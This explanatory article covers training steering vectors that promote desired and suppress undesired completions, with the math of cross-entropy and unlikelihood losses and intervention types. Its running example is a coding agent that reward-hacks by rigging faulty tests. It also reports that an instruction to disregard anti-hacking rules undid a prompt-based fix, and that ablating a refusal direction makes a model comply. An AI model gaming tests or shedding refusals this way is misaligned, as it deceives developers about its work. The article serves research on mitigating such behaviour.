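# Steering Language Models by Promoting Desired Outputs and Suppressing Undesired Ones

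## What does it mean to steer a model towards some outputs and away from others?

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and produces a completion, the text that follows. Steering a model means changing which completions it tends to produce after its original training has ended. One family of methods trains a single small addition to the model's internal computation, often just a list of a few thousand numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to make desired completions more probable and undesired ones less probable, while the rest of the model stays unchanged. Researchers study whether training the addition to do both achieves more than training it to do only one, how much strong steering damages the text, and whether the effect carries over to prompts not used in training.

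For example, someone might give a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code on its own, a programming task with tests that its code must pass. The tests contain errors, so correct code fails them. The agent can submit correct code, which is the desired output, or it can rig the tests, for instance by writing code that returns the expected wrong answer for exactly the inputs in the test file. Researchers call this undesired behavior reward hacking. When Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave such tasks to Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, it hacked in 27% of runs.

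### From next tokens to whole completions

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of the words "Thanks for all the", after which a model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other token. To write text, the software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the step.

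The probability of a whole completion follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and a completion y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Suppose the agent's next three tokens could be "I will submit", with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, each given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the completion a probability of 0.09. Such products shrink quickly, and twenty tokens at 80% each come to about 1%. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is −0.69 − 0.11 − 1.61 = −2.41. A sum closer to zero means a more probable completion.

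A completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is harder to raise than to lower. A completion is probable only if every token is probable given the tokens before it, so a single improbable token is enough to make the whole completion improbable. If the agent never writes "fake" after "I will", it cannot write the sentence "I will fake the expected output", though it can still write a paraphrase.

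### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. At each token position the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers whose length is the same at every layer. The vector begins as a representation of the token. Each layer takes it as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Layers also copy information from earlier token positions into the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream equals the sum of the starting vector and all the layer outputs so far, so whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication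 turns the stream at the current position into the logits for the next token.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream at a chosen layer. If h is the stream at some position, steering replaces it with

h + s · v,

where v is the steering vector and s, the steering factor, sets its strength and sign. Since every layer adds its own output to the stream anyway, the steering vector enters the computation like the output of one more layer, except that it is the same whatever the text.

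The effect is easiest to see at the end of the model, where, leaving aside a final rescaling step, a token's logit is the dot product of h with the token's vector e. Adding s · v to h therefore changes the logit by s times the dot product of v and e. Suppose that dot product is 0.5 larger for "submit" than for "fake". A steering factor of 4 then multiplies the odds of "submit" against "fake" by exp(2), or about 7.4, and a factor of −4 divides them by the same amount.

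Researchers usually add the vector in the middle of the model, where no such formula is available because the later layers apply non-linear functions to the sum of the vector and the rest of the residual stream. So the same vector can have different effects after different prompts, and doubling the steering factor may not double the effect. Finding out which completions a vector makes more likely requires running the model with the vector added.

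### Prompts, weights and activations

Adding a vector is only one way to change what a model does. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by what they modify: the input, the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), or the activations (the numbers it computes while it runs, including the residual stream).

Prompting modifies the input. It needs no training and almost no data, but its results can shift with the wording of an instruction or the order of examples. When Meek and colleagues added a list of principles against reward hacking to the agent's instructions, the hack rate fell from 27% to 2%. Most of that improvement disappeared when they added a sentence to the user's message telling the agent to disregard any rule that kept it from passing the tests. They argue that prompts are therefore less robust than changes to activations.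 The argument is plausible but incomplete, because they did not report how well their steering vectors work when the same sentence is added.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. Ostermann and colleagues recommend it for lasting, global changes. It reliably improves performance on the target task, but it requires a lot of computation and data and can weaken the model's existing abilities.

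The remaining option is to freeze the weights and train a small intervention. A steering vector for the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 768 numbers, while the model has 117 million weights. The change can be undone by no longer adding the vector. Some methods train a small set of extra weights and leave the original ones alone, so the boundary between steering and fine-tuning is not sharp. A vector aimed at one behaviour can also disturb others, because models often store several concepts in overlapping directions.

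Ostermann and colleagues also list the absence of gradient computation as a practical advantage of steering. This is true of applying a finished vector, but training one requires passing gradients (the directions in which small changes would lower the loss) back through the frozen model at every step, even though only the vector changes.

### Promotion, suppression and the combined objective

Promotion means training an intervention to make desired completions more likely, and suppression means training it to make undesired ones less likely. In the coding example, the prompt is the task plus the agent's reasoning so far. Meek and colleagues wrote desired completions such as "I should not reward hack. If this task is impossible, I should honestly submit." Their undesired completions are sentences from the agent's recorded reasoning in which it commits to a hack.

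A one-sided objective is a loss (the quantity that training minimizes) for either promoting desired outputs or suppressing undesired ones, but not both. A combined objective trains one intervention to do both, which some papers call mixed steering. This differs from training two vectors separately and then adding them, because neither vector would have adapted to the other.

Softmax is part of the reason to both promote desired outputs and suppress undesired ones. Suppose an agent has just written "I will", and the next token is "submit" with probability 10%, "fake" with 30% and something else with 60%. The table shows how these made-up probabilities change if we change only the logits of "submit" and "fake".

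| Change | "submit" | "fake" | anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| raise the logit of "submit" by 2.2 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| lower the logit of "fake" by 3.7 | 14% | 1% | 85% |
| both changes | 60% | under 1% | 40% |

Raising the logit for "submit" lowers the probability of every other token by the same proportion, so "fake" still has a one-in-six chance. Lowering the logit for "fake" nearly eliminates it, but most of the freed probability goes to tokens that nobody chose, which might begin an honest sentence, a different hack or nonsense. A real steering vector changes thousands of logits at once, over many tokens, and promotion alone may make an undesired completion much less likely than it does here. The table shows why a combined objective is attractive, but not how much it helps in practice.

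Any such objective also works on specific strings of text, but the developer cares about how the model behaves. An agent, for example, can rig a test in far more ways than the undesired completions show.

### How far promotion alone can go

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, tested promotion in its purest form: could a vector make a frozen model write one given sentence, word for word? They worked with the 117-million-weight GPT-2. For each target sentence they started from a random vector z and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise

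log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, z),

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the sentence. This is the logarithm of the completion's probability from before, now with the vector in place. Maximising it is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. The objective contained no undesired text.

The sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and were up to 128 tokens long. To test a vector, Subramani and colleagues gave the model only a start symbol, generated text by greedy decoding, and compared the result with the target using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences and is 100 for a perfect match. Vectors added after the attention step in the sixth of the model's twelve layers scored 100 when added at every position and 99.8 when added only at the first. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to a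 vector that reproduced the sentence exactly.

The score depended heavily on where the vectors were added. Vectors added to the initial token representations scored 34, and those added just before the logits scored 6.7. The low second score makes sense because a fixed vector there shifts each token's logit by the same amount at every position, which can favour certain words but can hardly put them in order. A vector added in the middle can influence the computation in the remaining layers.

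A few hundred numbers can thus raise the probability of a chosen text nearly to its maximum. But each of these vectors is specific to one sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether one vector can work across many tasks, most of them unseen, as the developer of the coding agent needs.

### Vectors computed from averages

Many steering vectors come from no training at all. The common recipe is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract the average for one set from the average for the other:

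v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B).

The result is a difference-in-means vector. Added to the stream, it pushes activations in the direction that leads from set B to set A.

Meek and colleagues built a steering vector from recordings of the agent. They split the agent's reasoning into pieces of about a sentence and used another language model to label those in which the agent hacked and those in which it explicitly declined to hack. For each label, they subtracted the average activation of the rest of the recording from that of the labelled pieces, then averaged these differences over recordings. They scaled the two directions to length one, subtracted the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction, and scaled the result to length one again. Adding this vector pushes the agent towards hacking, and subtracting it pushes the agent towards declining.

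This method uses both desired and undesired examples, but it does not have a combined objective, because the calculation contains no completion probabilities. It does not measure whether the vector makes an honest submission more probable or a hack less probable, and it does not correct the vector if it fails to do so. The averages also pick up every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, including differences unrelated to honesty. Meek and colleagues found such a case in their own vector. Passages in which the agent declines to hack tend to come shortly before it submits its work, so steering towards "decline" also pushes the agent towards ending the task, whether or not the work is done.

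The researchers also chose the layer at which the vector best distinguished hacking passages from declining ones, but a direction that separates two kinds of text well may not be the one that best changes what the model writes. Difference-in-means vectors can still steer effectively. Ostermann and colleagues rate them as needing less data and computation than trained interventions but generalising less well to new settings, though they describe these ratings as indicative.

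### A short history

Training language models to promote some outputs and suppress others predates steering vectors. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues trained whole models to raise the probability of the correct next token and lower that of unwanted ones, chiefly to stop the models from repeating themselves. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues trained a single vector instead of the model's weights, but only to promote desired outputs. In 2023, several groups computed vectors from contrasting texts without training them. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), introduced in 2024, trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected completions. According to Meek and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan introduced vectors in 2025 that were trained to make desired completions more likely and undesired ones less likely, with one vector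 per example. In 2026, Meek and colleagues extended this approach to train one vector on a whole collection of examples.

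## How do the cross-entropy and unlikelihood losses work together?

Meek and colleagues trained their vector by minimising a cross-entropy loss on the desired completions together with an unlikelihood loss on the undesired ones. Most of the evidence about combining these losses comes from earlier work on training whole models. The losses are easiest to understand at a single token position, where we can derive their exact effect on the logits in a few lines of algebra.

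### The losses and their gradients

The cross-entropy loss of a desired completion y after a prompt x is

L⁺ = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

and the unlikelihood loss of an undesired completion c is

L⁻ = −log(1 − p(c₁ | x)) − log(1 − p(c₂ | x, c₁)) − …

The combined objective is L⁺ + αL⁻, where α sets the weight of suppression relative to promotion. Each term of L⁺ falls to zero as the probability of the desired token approaches one, and each term of L⁻ does so as the probability of the undesired token approaches zero.

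Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each logit a small step against its gradient. Under softmax, raising a token's logit raises its own probability p at the rate p(1 − p) and lowers the probability of any other token k at the rate p · p_k. The cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, has derivative −1/p_y with respect to p_y. Multiplying this by p_y(1 − p_y) gives a gradient of p_y − 1 on the desired token's logit, and multiplying it by −p_y p_k gives p_k on every other logit. The gradients of the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p_c), follow in the same way from its derivative, 1/(1 − p_c). The last row of the table is a simpler suppression loss, discussed below.

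| Loss at one position | Gradient on the token's own logit | Gradient on the logit of any other token k |
|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy, −log p_y | p_y − 1 | p_k |
| unlikelihood, −log(1 − p_c) | p_c | −p_c p_k / (1 − p_c) |
| gradient ascent, +log p_c | 1 − p_c | −p_k |

A cross-entropy step raises the desired token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. An unlikelihood step lowers the undesired token's logit in proportion to its probability, p_c, and raises the other tokens' logits by the same total amount. Tokens that were already probable get most of this increase.

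### An example with three tokens

Suppose the undesired token has a probability of 0.6, the desired token 0.3 and some other token 0.1. The table shows the probabilities after one gradient step of size 1, with the change in each logit in brackets.

| Loss | Undesired | Desired | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| cross-entropy alone | 0.32 (−0.60) | 0.59 (+0.70) | 0.09 (−0.10) |
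| unlikelihood alone | 0.36 (−0.60) | 0.51 (+0.45) | 0.13 (+0.15) |
| sum of both | 0.15 (−1.20) | 0.77 (+1.15) | 0.09 (+0.05) |

Both losses lower the undesired token's logit by the same amount, because the gradient of each loss with respect to that logit equals the token's probability. Cross-entropy makes the other token, which is neither desired nor undesired, less probable, while unlikelihood makes it more probable.

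Part of the sum's large advantage over either loss alone comes from its longer step. A cross-entropy step of size 2 would give 0.12, 0.82 and 0.06, slightly better than the sum on all three tokens. When a known desired token competes directly with the undesired one, promoting the desired token already suppresses the undesired one.

The unlikelihood loss adds more at positions that the desired completions never reach. If the desired completion is "I will submit" and the undesired one is "I will fake the expected output", cross-entropy on the desired text has no term for anything after "fake". Unlikelihood also works when a developer has examples of bad behaviour but no agreed output to replace it.

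### From free logits to one vector

A steering vector cannot move the logits this freely. In the smallest GPT-2, the vector has only 768 numbers with which to adjust the logits of about 50,000 tokens, and the same numbers apply at every position and after every prompt.

At the end of the model, where v changes each token's logit by its dot product with the token's vector e, summing the logit gradients over the vocabulary gives the gradient on v:

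- for cross-entropy: (average of e over all tokens) − e_y
- for unlikelihood: p_c · (e_c − average of e over all tokens except c)

Both averages weight each token by its current probability. Promotion moves v towards the desired token's vector, and suppression moves it away from the undesired token's vector towards the average of the alternatives. The probabilities of tokens with similar vectors tend to rise and fall together. If the vectors for "submit" and "fake" were almost parallel and equally long, promoting one would promote the other, and only a very large v could separate their probabilities.

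When the steering vector is in the middle of the model, the logit gradients pass back through the later layers to reach it, and the training software sums the resulting gradients over all positions and examples. A step that helps on one example can hurt on another, which the three-token calculation cannot show.

### Why not simply reverse the cross-entropy loss?

A simpler way to suppress a token is to reverse the sign of its cross-entropy loss and minimise +log p_c. Researchers call this gradient ascent because each step increases the loss that ordinary training reduces.

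At a single position, gradient ascent and unlikelihood change the logits in the same direction. The unlikelihood gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by p_c / (1 − p_c), the odds of the undesired token. The two gradients are equal when the token's probability is 50%, and below that the unlikelihood gradient is smaller. At a probability of 1%, gradient ascent lowers the token's logit by 0.99 per unit step, while unlikelihood lowers it by 0.01.

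The gradient-ascent loss also has no minimum. Every tenfold reduction in p_c lowers it by another 2.3, however rare the token has become. The unlikelihood loss, by contrast, is about 0.01 when p_c is 1% and cannot fall below zero. In a combined objective, an unbounded suppression term can eventually outweigh the promotion term and keep changing the model when there is nothing useful left to suppress. This is a known danger in machine unlearning, where researchers train models to forget certain material.

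The unlikelihood loss has less effect as an undesired output becomes less likely, which is a drawback when an agent makes many decisions. The loss barely acts on a 1% chance of starting a hack, but an agent with that chance at each of 100 independent decision points will start at least one hack in 63% of runs.

### Where the unlikelihood loss came from

To measure the repetition they wanted to reduce, Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They then had it continue 50-word openings by 100 words. Under greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. In one continuation, the model listed a few languages and then repeated "Portuguese" until the end.

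"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" argues that cross-entropy training is a main cause of repetitive text, since it rewards probability on the correct next token without specifically targeting the wrong tokens that the model ranks highest. The paper's token-level objective adds an unlikelihood term at every position of the training text, which lowers the probability of undesired tokens. These are all the earlier tokens in the passage, except the correct next one. This choice requires no labeling, but it also penalizes many tokens that would be acceptable.

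The sequence-level loss uses text that the model generates by continuing an opening. Any generated token that is part of a repeated word sequence becomes the undesired token at its position, and the loss still penalises these tokens one at a time. Half of the updates used this loss, and the other half used the objective from the earlier training.

| Training | Duplicates, greedy decoding | Duplicates, beam search | Perplexity |
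|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| token-level unlikelihood added | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| sequence-level unlikelihood added | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| both added | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and extends the most probable ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average −log p per token, so a perplexity of 25 corresponds to an average probability of about 1 in 25.

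Welleck and colleagues report a 97% reduction in repetition, comparing the final model under beam search with the baseline under greedy decoding. The reduction is 87% when both use greedy decoding and 98% when both use beam search. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's text to the baseline's in 41 of 50 comparisons. They preferred text from the token-level version alone in only 17 of 30, which could be due to chance.

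The unlikelihood loss can change an existing model quickly, because the sequence-level stage took 1,500 updates. With a medium-sized GPT-2, it reduced duplicates from 51% to 4%. The model also predicted text better than the original GPT-2, with perplexity falling from 20.8 to 18.5, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles, without suppression, lowered perplexity to 15.8.

### Objections and successors

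Other groups found that the token-level loss raised perplexity more. Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, measured a perplexity of 16.1 with α = 1, compared with 13.2 for cross-entropy alone. Their alternative, ScaleGrad, rescales the model's probabilities during training to more strongly encourage words not yet used in the passage. It reached a perplexity of 14.2 and produced less repetition than unlikelihood.

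Lin and colleagues also object to the combined gradient. When the undesired token's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α), the gradient on the correct token grows in size as that token becomes more probable. They conclude that training would lower the correct token's probability to shrink the gradient. This does not follow, because gradient descent reduces the loss, not the size of the gradient. The gradient on the correct token's logit is negative for every value of the undesired token's probability, so each step raises that logit. In the three-token example, where the undesired token's probability is above the threshold for α = 1, adding unlikelihood increases the step on the correct token's logit from 0.70 to 1.15.

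Two other objections are better founded. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that unlikelihood raises irrelevant tokens, as it did with the third token above, and show that it may fail to lower every undesired token when a position has several. Suppose two undesired tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The term for the more probable token raises all other logits, including that of the less probable one. The net change in the less probable token's logit is −0.1 × (1 − 0.6/0.4) = +0.05, so a token marked for suppression becomes more probable. This can easily happen when the undesired list contains hundreds of earlier words. A steering vector trained on one undesired completion per prompt avoids this problem, because each position then has only one undesired token.

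Their replacement contrasts the correct token directly with the undesired ones:

log(1 + Σ exp(a_c − a_y)),

where a is a logit and the sum runs over the undesired tokens c. The gradient is zero on every token outside the comparison. In the three-token example, one step would raise the desired logit and lower the undesired logit by 0.67 each, leaving the third alone.

Adding the contrastive loss to cross-entropy when fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 reduced repeated four-token sequences under greedy decoding to 0.8%, compared with 34% for token-level unlikelihood and 14% for both unlikelihood versions together. Jiang and colleagues describe the effect on perplexity as minor, which is true for long passages, where it rose from 18.0 to 18.7, but not for passages of 50 tokens, where it rose from 26 to 64. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the contrastive version took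 its undesired tokens from only the preceding 60 tokens, while the unlikelihood version took them from all the preceding text.

Unlikelihood training also needs specific tokens to suppress. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) note that these can be hard to construct, for example when the only signal is a toxicity score for a whole text. They added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each complete continuation. In their experiments, the reward was one minus the share of repeated four-token sequences. On the smallest GPT-2 with greedy decoding, that share fell from about 5.6% with unlikelihood training to 0.9% or less, at similar perplexity. Other work applied the original unlikelihood loss to new tasks, such as generating keywords for documents in *Diverse Keyphrase Generation with Neural Unlikelihood Training* (2020).

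### Suppressing whole sentences

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended unlikelihood training from repeated words to undesired completions in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They wanted to stop a chatbot from contradicting itself. Their data paired statements with replies labelled as consistent or contradictory. The dataset's creators had inferred these labels from crowdworkers' annotations of the individual sentences. Li, Roller and colleagues trained the chatbot with cross-entropy on the consistent replies and with unlikelihood on every token of the contradictory ones. The combined objective for steering uses the two losses in the same way.

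Before this training, the model assigned higher probability to the words of contradictions than to those of many consistent replies, probably because a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the statement it contradicts. Contradictory replies had a perplexity of 12.5, and neutral replies 36.7. Training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, so the typical probability of each token fell from 8% to 0.4%. The perplexity of neutral replies rose only to 39.4, and that of ordinary dialogue only from 11.4 to 11.9. In a more realistic test with full conversations, the perplexity of contradictions rose much less, from 35.9 to 63.5.

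The training also made some acceptable replies less likely. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6 for replies that followed logically from a statement but came from a different conversation, even though training had promoted replies of that kind.

We can expect some loss of this sort when every token of a sentence counts as undesired. Suppose the four tokens of the hack "fake the expected output" follow "I will" and have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, each given the words before it. The harmful choice is "fake", but its term in the unlikelihood loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36, while the term for "the" is −log 0.1 = 2.30. Only 6% of the total unlikelihood loss comes from "fake", and the rest comes from words that any fluent writer would put after it.

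The two losses conflict when a desired and an undesired completion of the same prompt start with the same token, such as "I". The cross-entropy loss raises that token's probability, and the unlikelihood loss lowers it. With one completion of each kind and α = 1, the gradients cancel at a probability of 0.5. Training would therefore push a probability of 0.9 down toward 0.5, even though both completions start with "I".

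Penalising too many tokens can damage a model's output. In one test, Welleck and colleagues penalised random tokens from the model's own continuations, rather than repeated words. Under greedy decoding, penalising 10% of the tokens reduced duplicates from 43% to 25%, but penalising 90% left duplicates at 43% and halved the number of distinct words the model used, from 10,600 to 5,300. Under beam search, even penalising 90% reduced duplicates and increased the number of distinct words, so the damage depended on the decoding method as well as the loss.

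Training the whole model may avoid some of this damage, because the model can learn to make a word improbable in one context without changing its probability in another. In an example from Li and colleagues, the perplexity of the reply "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 in a context where a speaker had said they did not like running, and fell from 26.2 to 3.1 where a speaker had said they did. A steering vector adds the same numbers in both contexts, so any such distinction has to come from how the frozen layers respond to it.

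### Penalising the sequence as a unit

One alternative is to apply the unlikelihood formula once, to the probability P of the whole completion: −log(1 − P). The gradient on the logit of each undesired token is then

P / (1 − P) · (1 − p),

where p is that token's own probability. Predictable words now receive the least pressure. For "fake the expected output", P is about 0.15, and the logit of "fake" moves down seven times as far as that of "the". Under the per-token loss it moves only a third as far.

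This loss works poorly on long sentences because P shrinks with length. If a sentence has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 80%, every logit would move by only 0.002. The loss is close to zero, as if the sentence were already suppressed, even though greedy decoding would still produce it word for word.

Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Click*, kept the focus on the whole sequence but avoided this problem by working with log-probabilities. Their loss compares an undesired completion c with a desired completion y of the same prompt:

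max(0, γ + log p(c | x) − log p(y | x)).

The margin loss pushes the log-probabilities of the desired and undesired completions apart until the desired one is ahead by a margin γ, which was 20 in the toxicity experiment. It then stops. Until then, the gradient from the undesired completion is the same as in gradient ascent. It is 1 − p on each token, where p is the token's probability, so predictable words are still pushed down only weakly. Preference losses are closely related, since they also compare two completions of one prompt.

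Zheng and colleagues tested the loss on a 365-million-weight chatbot, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke offensive replies. They sampled 25 replies per conversation. At least one was toxic in 45.0% of conversations after ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic replies, 45.3% with per-token unlikelihood added, and 8.4% with their method, Click. The two suppression methods produced about equally fluent replies, with a perplexity under a larger model of 6.3 for unlikelihood and 6.5 for Click, compared with 5.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

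The sequence-level loss may not explain all of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues built their training pairs from the chatbot's own replies, while the unlikelihood baseline seems to have used toxic replies from the dataset, which the chatbot might rarely have produced anyway. They also used one classifier, trained on the dataset's labels, to choose the pairs and score the results, which favours their method, though human raters agreed that its replies were less toxic. Per-token unlikelihood failed here but had a large effect in Li and colleagues' experiments. However, Li and colleagues scored fixed replies from a dataset, whereas Zheng and colleagues scored what the model wrote. A loss can make a given set of undesired sentences very improbable without preventing the model from producing others.

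## Where in the model is the change made, and in what form?

The cross-entropy and unlikelihood losses depend only on the probabilities of completions, so they can train any intervention that changes those probabilities differentiably. The simplest intervention adds a vector to the residual stream. Others remove or limit part of the stream, or change it by an amount that depends on the text.

### Adding, removing and limiting

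Let u be a direction in the residual stream, written as a vector of length one. The dot product p = u · h, called the projection, measures how far the stream h extends in that direction. In the coding example, p might be high when the agent is about to rig a test. Four operations change the projection and leave the rest of the stream alone:

- Addition, h + s · u, changes the projection to p + s.
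- Ablation, h − p · u, sets it to zero.
- Capping, h − max(0, p − τ) · u, lowers it to a threshold τ if it is above τ.
- Flooring, h + max(0, τ − p) · u, raises it to τ if it is below τ.

Each operation has n trainable numbers, where n is the length of the residual stream. Researchers usually set the steering factor s and the threshold τ by hand.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and we want to suppress whatever u stands for. The table shows the results of applying addition (with a steering factor of −4), ablation, and capping (at 2) to four activations.

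| Activation | Projection | Addition | Ablation | Capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (2.6, 1.8) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2, 1) |
| (3, −1) | 1 | (0.6, −4.2) | (2.4, −1.8) | unchanged |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (1.6, −6.2) | unchanged | unchanged |
| (−5, 0) | −3 | (−7.4, −3.2) | (−3.2, 2.4) | unchanged |

The projection of (5, 5) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Capping it at 2 subtracts 5 · u = (3, 4), which leaves (2, 1).

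Addition changes all four activations. It leaves (5, 5) with a projection of 3, and it moves (4, −3), which had nothing to suppress, to a projection of −4. Ablation leaves only (4, −3) unchanged, because it is exactly at right angles to u, and few real activations are. It also raises the projection of (−5, 0) from −3 to 0, which is the wrong direction for suppression. One-sided ablation, h − max(0, p) · u, avoids this by changing only positive projections, so it is the same as capping at zero.

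Capping changes only (5, 5), but this selectivity requires a threshold above the projections of ordinary text. A cap at −8 would change all four activations. Meek and colleagues tested caps between 0 and −16 on their coding agent, so the selectivity of these caps depends on where the agent's ordinary reasoning lies along the direction.

They expect capping to cause less disturbance than addition because it makes smaller changes, makes them at fewer tokens, and keeps the projection within a known limit. To compare the two, they measure each change relative to how much the agent's activations normally vary in that direction. A shift of 4 is minor if the activations often vary by 10, but if they rarely vary by even 1, it produces activations unlike any the model normally computes.

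### Different operations for promotion and suppression

A developer might want a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a cake recipe. The projection on a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction is probably close to zero while the model writes the recipe, so ablation or a cap above zero would have little effect. Addition and flooring can introduce the concept.

If the developer instead wants the model never to mention the bridge, ablation and capping can act mainly when the concept appears. Subtracting the vector changes the activations at every token and makes the projection onto the vector negative at most of them. A strongly negative projection may represent some other concept, or nothing the model has learned to use, rather than the absence of the bridge.

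Meek and colleagues capped the hacking direction because the agent's reasoning already contained hacking. They set a floor on a second direction, which marks passages where the agent cites its anti-hacking principles, because the agent never cites those principles when they aren't in its prompt. However, simply adding that direction's vector reduced hacking more than the floor did.

The same vector can also promote or suppress a concept, depending on the operation applied. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RePS, a training method based on a preference loss. RePS adds the vector when the loss rewards the concept and applies one-sided ablation when the loss penalises it.

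Promoting one output can also suppress another. For example, promoting honest submissions makes hacks less probable. Ablation can also promote a behaviour that the removed component was suppressing. If a direction carries a model's tendency to refuse requests, removing it can make the model comply. The effect of ablation at one layer may not last, since later layers can write the same component into the residual stream again.

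### Interventions with more parameters

Low-rank representation fine-tuning, or LoReFT, replaces the projection with a value computed from the activation itself. In its smallest form, with rank one, it is

h + (w · h + b − u · h) · u,

where training adjusts the vectors u and w and the number b. The new projection on u is w · h + b. If w equals u, this is addition of b · u. If w is zero, every activation gets the projection b, an operation called clamping, and if b is zero as well, the result is ablation. Training can find any of these or something in between. It cannot find a cap, because the formula has no threshold.

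LoReFT with rank r edits r directions at once. The vectors u and w become matrices U and W with r columns each, and b becomes a list of r numbers. The columns of U are at right angles to one another.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes weights instead of activations. It replaces a weight matrix M with M + BA, where A has r rows and B has r columns. For an input x, A computes r numbers, and B turns them into a change of B(Ax) in the layer's output. This change has no constant part, unlike the change from adding a fixed vector to activations. BA has the same shape as M, so a developer can add it to M after training without making the model larger.

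The table gives parameter counts for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a common length for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

| Intervention | Formula | Trained numbers | For n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition, ablation, capping or flooring | as above | n | 4,096 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | h + U(Wᵀh + b − Uᵀh) | 2rn + r | 32,772 |
| LoRA, rank 4, on one n × n matrix | M + BA | 2rn | 32,768 |

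LoRA usually changes several matrices in many layers, which multiplies the number of parameters it adds. Vectors can also be added in many layers. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. In a model with eight billion parameters, the vectors increased the parameter count by 0.0016%. They report that, on mathematical reasoning, this was as accurate as training all the weights with reinforcement learning.

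Extra parameters can make steering worse when training data is scarce. Bao and colleagues found that a rank-one edit of representations could overfit 72 training examples, steering the model on the training instructions but not on new ones.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers mostly steer near the middle of the model. Bao and colleagues used layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 32 of Qwen2.5-32B. They chose these layers, which are 38% to 50% of the way through the models, because earlier work had found that vectors usually perform best there. The GPT-2 vectors trained to reproduce sentences also worked far better in the middle than at either end. Early layers have probably not yet combined words into concepts such as "hacking".

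Meek and colleagues steered at layer 35 of 64, which they had chosen for their difference-in-means vector. They used the same layer for their trained vectors for consistency, but a different layer might have worked better for those.

The choice of tokens matters because of attention, the part of a layer that copies information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones to get the attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much it copies from each position. It then averages the values, which contain the information to be copied, using these weights, multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

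Most steering vectors are full-sequence vectors, which are added at every token of the prompt and completion. Meek and colleagues steered every token of an agent's reasoning but not the prompt. A third option is to steer only the prompt.

### Steering only the prompt

Bao and colleagues argue that full-sequence vectors interfere with the model's computation too often, and they propose a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), which is added to a few prompt tokens. A model processes its prompt once and stores the keys and values of every prompt token. Adding the vector to a prompt token's representation at one layer changes that token's keys and values in all later layers, which can affect every generated token through attention. If the vector is added to the last prompt token, it also influences the first generated token directly.

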